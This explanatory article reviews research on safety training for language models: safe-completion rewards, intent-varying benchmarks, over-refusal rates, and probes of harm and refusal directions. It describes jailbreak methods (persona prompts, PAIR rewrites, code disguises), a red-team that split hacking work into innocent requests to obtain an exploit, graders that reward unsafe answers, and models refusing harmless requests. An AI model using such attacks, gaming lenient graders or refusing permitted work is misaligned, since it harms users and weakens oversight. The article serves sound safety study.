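OpenAI trained its earlier model o3 to either comply with a request or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with the pyrotechnics question, which o3 answered in one phrasing and refused in another. When the question resembled an engineering exercise, in its reasoning, o3 described it as a technical design problem and went straight to planning a concise answer. When the phrasing was blunter, o3 classified the question as a request for instructions for using an explosive device, concluded that policy required a refusal, and wrote a one-line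 apology.

The two requests asked for the same figures, and the blunter one didn't mention hurting anyone, so answering either would have enabled the same things. The model still responded differently to the two wordings, as it would if it were using a topic heuristic. But a single pair chosen as an illustration can't show how often this happens.

A model that only chooses between complying and refusing also has no incentive to leave anything out when it complies. For a subject like virology, safety policy writers must then either block legitimate questions or let some dangerous detail through.

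GPT-5 declined to give the figures when asked with the engineering phrasing. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a calculation template with no numbers. This answer would be less useful than o3's to both a licensed professional and someone building a bomb. The paper doesn't include GPT-5's response to the blunter phrasing, so the example shows that GPT-5 gave a more careful answer to this phrasing, but not whether it is more consistent across phrasings.

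### How the training works

Safe-completion training has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage builds on deliberative alignment. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The new model trains on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the prompt.

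The main change at this stage is that the model chooses between three kinds of response instead of two. If the request is harmless, it answers directly. If the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it, the model gives high-level guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help with any part of the request, it declines politely, gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The answer is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

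OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which the policy calls "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, leaks of sensitive data and ideas for carrying out a crime can all count. For example, the policy permits a broad overview of well-known car theft methods but not targeted help with stealing a car.

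This standard is close to reasoning about harm, but a policy only determines which answers the graders should reward. A model could still learn to produce those answers by reacting to a request's subject or wording.

### Working through the reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the safety of each answer and another scores its helpfulness. Both see only the prompt and the final answer, so this is an answer-level reward. For response $i$, the reward is

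$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

where the helpfulness score $h_i$ and the safety score $s_i$ both run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for borderline, less serious ones. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

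Some invented scores for three answers to a harmful request show how this works:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Safety, lenient grader | Reward, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Helpful redirection | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Full unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

An outcome-only safety reward would give the first two answers the same score. The product scores the redirection six times as high as the bare refusal, so training should favor the redirection. The product also improves on the Qwen team's hybrid reward, under which even a considerate refusal could not score above −5.

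The last two columns show the effect of a safety grader that is too lenient. Once the unsafe answer's safety score exceeds 0.6, it gets a higher reward than the redirection, and training pushes the model towards it. With a safety-only reward, the same lenient grader would give the unsafe answer 0.7 and the other two 1.0, so the unsafe answer would still come last. The safety grader's accuracy therefore matters much more when helpfulness is also rewarded, because the most dangerous answer is often also the one that best satisfies the request.

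A grader that is usually strict but sometimes misses a violation can also score unsafe answers above refusals. Suppose it gives unsafe answers a safety score of 1 in a fraction $q$ of cases and 0 in the rest. The full unsafe answer then receives an average reward of $q$, which is higher than the reward for a bare refusal when $q$ exceeds 10%. The Jev classifier's rate of confident misses, about 11%, is already above that threshold. The redirection still receives a much higher reward at that error rate, but training can reinforce redirections only if the model produces them. The supervised stage makes this much more likely.

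Even an accurate grader leaves some incentive to break the policy slightly. An answer with one detail too many might score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.64, which is a little more than the fully compliant redirection gets. This kind of training might therefore produce fewer severe violations without eliminating minor ones.

### What the product rewards most

We can apply the same scores to the invented set of 150 prompts, of which 60 are harmful and 30 are harmless but on the same risky topics. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless prompt earns 1.0, while for any prompt a redirection earns 0.6 and a bare refusal earns 0.1.

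| What the model does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Refuses everything bluntly | 15 |
| Refuses bluntly on risky topics, answers the rest | 69 |
| Redirects on risky topics, answers the rest | 114 |
| Redirects only the harmful prompts, answers the rest | 126 |

The second and third rows describe topic heuristics, which treat every prompt on a risky topic alike. Replacing blunt refusals with redirections gains 45 points, while learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones on the same topics gains only another 12. A model that redirects every prompt on a risky topic would therefore get about 90% of the best possible reward.

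The real gap is probably larger, because a redirection is less helpful to someone whose question was harmless and so should score lower. Whatever the exact numbers are, the product reward gives a model a strong incentive to respond better when it is suspicious, and a weaker one to be suspicious of the right things. It could also make a topic heuristic harder to notice, because the model would no longer be refusing.

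### How safe completion compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The second comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that also differ in many other ways.

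The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, and graded the answers. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and had little effect on the safety of answers to benign or malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

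Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled comparison. A flat refusal scores 1, an answer that offers only safety information scores 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point without helping anyone commit a crime, by replacing "I can't help with that" with a short explanation of the risks. The improvement was small on dual-use prompts, where judgement matters most.

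That small improvement may understate the benefit, because the helpfulness average includes only safe answers. When a refusal-trained model answers a risky question in full, the unsafe answer is excluded. If safe-completion training turns it into a safe partial answer, that answer is included, perhaps scored a 2 or a 3, and can lower the average even though the response has improved.

OpenAI also had people compare the models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers saw each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated safety by their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's policy, and said which answer was more helpful.

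| Model | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties (17% in the controlled pair and 12% between o3 and GPT-5). The safety gains are modest, but the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half from o3 to GPT-5. These results are more convincing than the automatic grades because the reviewers weren't applying the policy OpenAI used in training.

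### Milder mistakes

Yuan and colleagues also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were, and found that safe-completion models made milder mistakes. The difference is clearest in biology, where they tested the models on 620 prompts. Many could lead to dangerous answers if the model went into full detail, while others only looked risky. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% moderately and 3.7% highly), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

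These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers only. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so serious harm fell by more overall than the two percentages show. Some of that drop could come from GPT-5's other improvements. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the two versions were about equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the milder mistakes to models being more cautious about potentially unsafe content even when they comply. The reward may also contribute, because a minor violation lowers the score while a serious one reduces it to zero. This explanation fits the results on malicious prompts about illegal activity particularly well. There, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly *less* safe than the refusal-trained one, and the researchers suggest that the additional failures were probably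 of low severity.

### Was it the reward?

The controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models were trained on different demonstrations as well as with different rewards. The safe-completion model was first trained on demonstrations of three kinds of response, then with the product reward. The refusal-trained model was first trained on demonstrations of complying or refusing, then with a reward for refusing when it should. The safe-completion demonstrations alone might explain much of the improvement in helpfulness, because they taught the model to offer alternatives before it received any reward.

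Training two more versions of the model would separate the effects of the demonstrations and the reward. One would learn from the safe-completion demonstrations but train with the refusal reward, and the other would learn from refusal demonstrations but train with the safe-completion reward. If the first behaved like the full safe-completion model, most of the effect would come from the demonstrations.

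The baseline's reward depended on whether refusing was the correct decision, so a model that refused everything would not have earned the maximum reward. This means the baseline wasn't trained with an outcome-only safety reward, either. The comparison therefore shows that one set of training methods worked better than another, but it doesn't measure how much a model gains when helpfulness is added to a reward for safety alone.

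OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits safe-completion training for the faster GPT-5 model's improvement over GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity. That is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and the faster GPT-5 model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech.

### Keeping the task the same and changing the intent

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models adjust their help to the situation, using 115 sets of prompts that share a task but differ in the user's apparent intent. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious prompt, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use one, for 805 prompts in total. In an invented example of such a set, one user wants to get back into their own locked account, another asks how people get into locked accounts, and a third wants to get into an ex-partner's account.

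GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first reduced unsafe prompts from a public dataset to summaries of the underlying task, without the operational details. They kept only the summaries for which they agreed on the type of harm and the type of help requested. GPT-5.4 wrote extra summaries for rare combinations of harm and help, then turned each summary into three prompts of similar detail and difficulty. It rewrote any prompt that Sonnet judged to have the wrong intent. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and judged that nearly 98% of the dual-use prompts had both plausible benign and plausible harmful uses.

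The design keeps the task and the level of detail roughly constant while intent varies, which ordinary tests don't do. If the malicious prompts in a test are also more technical than the benign ones, a model may appear to respond to intent when it is responding to technical language.

Intent and harm are different, though. Anyone can claim a good reason for wanting dangerous instructions, which is partly why OpenAI's method focuses on the content of the answer. A model that withheld the same dangerous detail from all three users could be reasoning well about harm, but OpenSafeIntent might give it a lower score for being less useful to the benign user. A model could also react to suspicious phrases in the malicious prompt without considering the consequences. The paraphrases test harm reasoning more directly because they change the wording but keep the meaning.

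### How 20 models did

Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and had Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers for helpfulness and harm. Their utility score is the helpfulness score for a safe answer and zero for an unsafe one. This score has the same form as OpenAI's reward, except that safety is either 0 or 1.

They also measured the share of sets in which a model answered the benign, dual-use and malicious prompts all safely. Suppose a model answers nine prompts from three sets and three of its answers are unsafe. Its average safety is 67% however the failures fall. If all three are in one set, the other two sets are fully safe, but if there is one failure in each, none are. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 had more fully safe sets. (A model that refused everything would have a perfect record on this measure, so it needs to be read alongside utility.)

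The table gives results for some of the models. The last two columns show the average gap between a model's best and worst utility across the five wordings of a dual-use prompt, first for all answers and then for safe answers only.

| Model | Utility, all prompts | Utility, dual-use | Gap, all answers | Gap, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
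| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The overall utility scores can't get close to 1, because there is often little a model can safely do for a malicious user. The dual-use scores are more informative, and they are low mainly because so many answers were unsafe, not because the safe answers were unhelpful. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use prompt in a set safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use one. Models refused only about 2% of dual-use prompts outright.

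For these prompts, then, the main problem was no longer over-refusal. The models were willing to help but often gave away too much.

### When high-level answers are unsafe

High-level guidance is central to safe-completion training, so it matters whether such answers are really safe. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
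|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. An answer can leave out the steps and still explain which weakness to exploit or why an attack works. The safest approach was to change the task, for instance from getting into a locked account to protecting one, and give specific help with the new task.

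Leaving out detail may still make answers safer, despite this comparison. Models probably give high-level answers to prompts that already look dangerous and direct answers to those that look fairly harmless. The high-level answers might have been even less safe with more detail. The low figure for safer versions of the task also partly follows from how the category is defined, since it includes only answers that move away from the risky request.

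Models gave fully safe sets of answers most often when users asked for plans or procedures, and considerably less often when they asked for explanations or troubleshooting. One possible reason is that models have learned to treat requests for step-by-step instructions as a warning sign. An explanation of how a system fails can be just as useful to an attacker, but it doesn't look like a set of instructions. The benchmark doesn't directly test whether models rely on the form of a request in this way.

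### Flips under rewording

Each dual-use prompt came in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, models answered all five wordings safely for 53% of prompts and all five unsafely for 21%. For another 25%, some answers were safe and others weren't. Reasoning about harm should give the same result for every wording, so these mixed results suggest that models often depend on something more superficial.

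Some flips could be due to chance, however. Most of the models ran at their default settings, under which the same prompt can get different answers. Even if the wording has no effect, a model that answers a prompt safely 95% of the time will give both safe and unsafe answers in 23% of sets of five, by the same formula that gives the chance of a mixed group in GRPO. To find out how much the wording matters, researchers would need to repeat each wording several times and check whether the answers vary more between wordings than within them.

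GPT-5.4's utility varied by 0.27 between wordings when all its answers were counted, but by only 0.08 when only the safe ones were. Its safe answers were about equally helpful, so most of the variation came from answers that crossed the safety limits. Sonnet 4.6's answers varied a lot in helpfulness even when they were safe.

### Noticing a risk and acting on it

A model that answers unsafely may not have noticed the risk, or may have noticed it but given away too much anyway. To distinguish these cases, Uppaal and colleagues showed a model each dual-use prompt it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answer, and asked whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they counted the case as a failure to detect the risk. Otherwise, they counted it as a failure to act on the risk.

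Both kinds of failure were common, and their balance varied widely across models. GPT-5.4 could more often identify that an answer needed limits, but had not kept to those limits when it answered. Uppaal and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with safe-completion training. The pattern would also mean that a model can identify the right kind of response without producing it.

The test may overstate how much the models noticed, because asking which response is appropriate hints that something might be wrong. A model that never considered the risk while answering could still recognise it when asked. The result is better evidence that the models could have identified the risk than that they did so at the time.

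The grader, Sonnet, may underrate harm on dual-use prompts. Uppaal and colleagues had the four students rate one model's responses to 120 prompts. On a scale from 0 to 3, Sonnet's harm ratings were on average 0.71 points lower than the students' on dual-use prompts, but only 0.08 lower on benign and malicious prompts. The true rate of unsafe dual-use answers may therefore be higher than the benchmark reports. A grader with the same bias would also be risky to use for training with a product reward, because it would be most lenient on the requests where errors most easily change the ranking of answers.

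### What newer models do with gray-area requests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses "safe completion rate" as its main measure of how models respond to harmful requests. Despite its name, the rate measures only whether the model's response and actions comply with the safety policy, so a flat refusal counts as a success. OpenAI checks separately whether the model refuses legitimate requests.

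On difficult prompts drawn from real conversations, Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety evaluation. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless, judgmental warnings. Doing better on both measures suggests that Astra is better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and doesn't just have a different threshold for refusing.

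OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. Astra improved on all of these tests, which are a harder version of the gray-area problem because a model that judges each message separately would miss the danger. OpenAI has also trained the model to apply a stricter limit, covering more dual-use requests, to users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same question can get different answers depending on who asks.

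Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, gives results for harmful requests and for benign requests on sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests through its API with no system prompt, and also with the claude.ai app's system prompt.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, no system prompt → claude.ai | Refusals of benign requests, no system prompt → claude.ai |
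|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.7% → 99.5% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% → 98.5% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% → 99.2% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% → 99.5% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

Refusals of benign requests have almost disappeared from this test, though not from harder ones such as OR-Bench's hard subset. Anthropic's figures also leave out the separate safety classifiers it runs alongside Fable 5.1, which it says will still block some benign or borderline uses.

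Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful responses than the older models. Most of its gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to give a dose for an injection but described specific ways to make the injection safer. Anthropic notes that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of these responses discouraged drug use. A harm reduction worker might well consider the injection advice a good partial answer. Whether a partial answer counts as safe depends on the developer's criteria, and a model can only learn the criteria its graders apply.

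Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's ultimate purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did. But neither company has published enough about how it trained these models to show whether a reward, the demonstrations or something else produced their behaviour. The models also change quickly. For example, Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, again with extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the publicly available version (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

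A reward for individual answers would struggle to prevent misuse that is spread across several requests. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, split hacking tasks into small requests that were each defensive or educational, and never told the model the overall goal. In four sessions, the testers got a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the parts that turned the material into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help, so the added danger may have been small. But each of Fable's answers was within policy, so a grader scoring them one at a time would have had no reason to mark any of them down.

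## Do safety-trained models represent harm internally?

Asking a model about a risky request, as Uppaal and colleagues did, can't show whether it detected the risk when it first answered. To find that out, researchers examine the numbers the model computes while answering.

Their results suggest that models carry information about harm, that this information is partly separate from the decision to refuse, and that much of it comes from pretraining. However, the usual measurements of this information are also affected by the wording and format of a request, and the studies that compare models before and after safety training don't isolate the effect of a reward.

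### How to look for harm in a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To look for a concept, researchers collect the activations for two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, at the same layer and position in the prompt. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish the two sets using only these activations.

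A simpler method is to average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other. If $\mu$ is the average for a set, the difference-in-means direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The inner product of $v$ with a new prompt's activations gives that prompt a score. With a cutoff, this score works as a probe.

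Suppose a toy model has only two activations. The first tracks harm, and the second tracks how much a prompt reads like a how-to request. The harmful prompts in our dataset are mostly how-to requests and average (4, 3), while the harmless ones average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Projected onto this direction, harmful prompts score 4.8 on average and harmless ones −0.2, and a cutoff halfway between, at 2.3, separates the two sets well. But the direction mixes harm with format because the two are correlated in the dataset. The probe therefore flags a harmless how-to request at (1, 3), which scores 3.0, and misses a harmful request in some other format at (4, −1), which scores only 1.6.

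Even a perfect probe would only show that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A model could compute how harmful a request is and still refuse because of a keyword. To test for use, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If steering along this direction makes the model refuse to give a cake recipe, something along the direction affects refusal. The cause of the refusal might not be harm, because steering along a mixed direction changes everything in the mix at once. In the toy model, adding $5v$ raises the harm number by 3 and the format number by 4.

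### One refusal direction or several?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that one direction largely mediates refusal in chat models.

But models refuse for many reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether all refusals share that direction. They assembled 11 sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that were too vague to answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as human. One set, from XSTest, covered over-refusal. In each of three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed a direction for each set from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones.

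The directions clearly differed. In Gemma 2, most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few had similarities close to zero. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on refusal rates. Whichever direction the team added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. Steering this strong leaves little room for differences, but according to the paper, the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they made Gemma refuse. For example, the direction for vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, and some of the safety directions produced moral judgements.

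To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that different kinds of refusal share a small core of features, while many other features are specific to a particular style or subject.

A control that also makes a model refuse vague requests can't be measuring harm alone. If safety training mainly strengthened this shared core, the model would refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. The Qwen team's guard-only model may have changed in this way, but nobody examined its activations.

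### Separating harm from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two groups could track either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguishes the two using cases where models refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones.

They compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because the chat format adds markers after the instruction to close the user's turn. At both positions, the model has already processed the full instruction.

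At each position, the study located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. It then checked which cluster was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it accepted and harmless instructions it refused. None of the instructions used jailbreak techniques.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
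|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused or complied, while activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether it refused or complied. They also checked nearby positions, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, grouped by harm in every model.

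The second row matters most for over-refusal. At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for the requests in that row looked like those for other harmless requests, but it still refused them. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' football example, a model's written reasoning mentioned the innocent meaning of "shoot" before the model declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues note that the clusters at the end of the prompt could have another explanation. The activations there might also track harm, with the model misjudging the requests it got wrong. To rule this out, they used steering, with a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction computed at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

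Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. The team's solution was the reply-inversion test. After the user's instruction, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for a word that normally begins a helpful answer. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

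| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Reversed: "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal on an ordinary request but to "Certainly" in this test, so it can't just be making words of refusal more likely. A change in how the model assesses the request would explain both responses.

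### Objections to the reply-inversion test

Readers of the team's online summary raised two objections. One was that the text reversed the expected answers by pairing refusal words with harmful requests. The figure caption gives them correctly, so the error was only in the description.

The other objection came from a reader called jamies, who asked whether the "refusal rate" in the results was really the rate of "No" answers. If so, jamies argued, steering along the refusal direction hadn't made the model refuse, because a model that refuses would decline to answer the question. This might undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

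One author confirmed that the rate counted "No" answers. The author said the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, which is to bring out words that carry the meaning of refusal in a given context. Whether models also have a higher-level concept of declining to answer is an open question. The author expected that, without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", a steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline to answer, and sometimes still say something like "No".

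The objection weakens the evidence about the refusal direction, but not the evidence about the harmfulness direction. "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and the kind of word that the refusal direction promotes, so the cake example can't show that the model's assessment stayed the same. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". This probably happened because the direction promotes negative words, not because the model came to consider bomb-making harmless.

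However, the test doesn't distinguish harm from the appearance of harm. A direction that tracked alarming language could also make a model refuse a cake recipe and say that the request might cause harm.

Zhao and colleagues also used the clusters at the end of the instruction as a safety filter called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests that attackers had reworded to be persuasive, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. Its signal also changed little when the team fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. Training can therefore change whether a model refuses without much change in how it represents harm.

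### Tying refusal to harm

If a model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, linking its internal signals for harmfulness and refusal might make it less likely to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to link the two signals.

Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. Jailbreaks exploited this gap in different ways. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal, PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. Once the model started writing a harmful answer, the harm signal came back strongly for the persona and PAIR attacks. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it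 produces it, but the signal may have come back simply because a harmful answer contains more alarming words than a disguised request.

HARC adds the following losses during fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine similarity between the activations just after the instruction and the refusal direction, and $m$ is a margin. For example, with $m = 0.3$, a jailbreak with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$ has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises $p_{\text{ref}}$. A wrongly refused harmless question with $p_{\text{harm}} = -0.2$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ has a loss of 0 +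 0.2, so training lowers $p_{\text{ref}}$. Similar losses apply to the first 32 tokens of the response. The training also teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts explicitly and keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

The table compares HARC with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The first column of numbers averages results across four kinds of jailbreak, and the other two measure over-refusal.

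| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Refused, XSTest | Refused, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

HARC made both models safer than supervised training did, with far less over-refusal. Its harmless training prompts were ordinary conversations, without the borderline prompts that helped TARS. We would expect this result if the models already had usable information about harm but their refusals didn't depend on it enough.

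But the comparison doesn't prove that linking the signals caused the difference. HARC also penalises changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts, which the supervised baseline doesn't do, and that penalty alone might account for much of the lower over-refusal. The losses also push both signals up on prompts labelled harmful and down on prompts labelled harmless, which doesn't directly make refusal depend on harm.

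Chua and colleagues stress that HARC can only strengthen an existing harm signal. Attacks disguised as code produced little signal before HARC, and their success rate against Llama fell only from 35% to 29%.

The signal may also measure more than harm. The team computed its prompt directions from 300 harmful prompts in one dataset, AdvBench, and 300 harmless ones in another, UltraChat. Like the prompts in the toy example, the two sets may differ in ways besides harm.

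### When probes react to form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the last-token, last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts, but accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTails detected only 29% of those in HarmBench.

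A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was more than 95% accurate on most of the dataset combinations, so the high scores didn't require a language model.

The team then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for the new version is benign. These are the results for Gemma-3-4B, with harmless training prompts from a dataset called Dolly:

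| Source of harmful prompts | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, harmless rewrites | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100.0% | 27.5% | 72.5 |
| HarmBench | 99.3% | 25.5% | 73.8 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100.0% | 37.0% | 63.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 99.3% | 18.0% | 81.3 |

Across all the models and datasets in this experiment, accuracy fell by 63 to 91 points. An accuracy of 27.5% means the probe flagged 72.5% of the harmless rewrites as malicious. But a probe that responded only to form would have flagged all of them, so the content of the prompts seems to have had some influence.

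When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the harmless rewrites, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%, which confirms that the probes relied heavily on form. They also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

Wang and colleagues blame the probes rather than the models. When they asked three models whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts came from the original datasets, where a model that reacted only to alarming words could score well. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

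### Do the two findings conflict?

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal, and Wang and colleagues separated it from form. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. In the toy model, steering along the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the harm number, which could change the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". The same direction would still flag a request for a bread recipe if the request looked like the harmful prompts in the dataset.

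So a model can represent harm even if a probe trained on it mostly detects form. Form alone also probably doesn't explain the reply-inversion results, since there is no obvious reason making a cake request look more like a how-to question would lead a model to call it dangerous.

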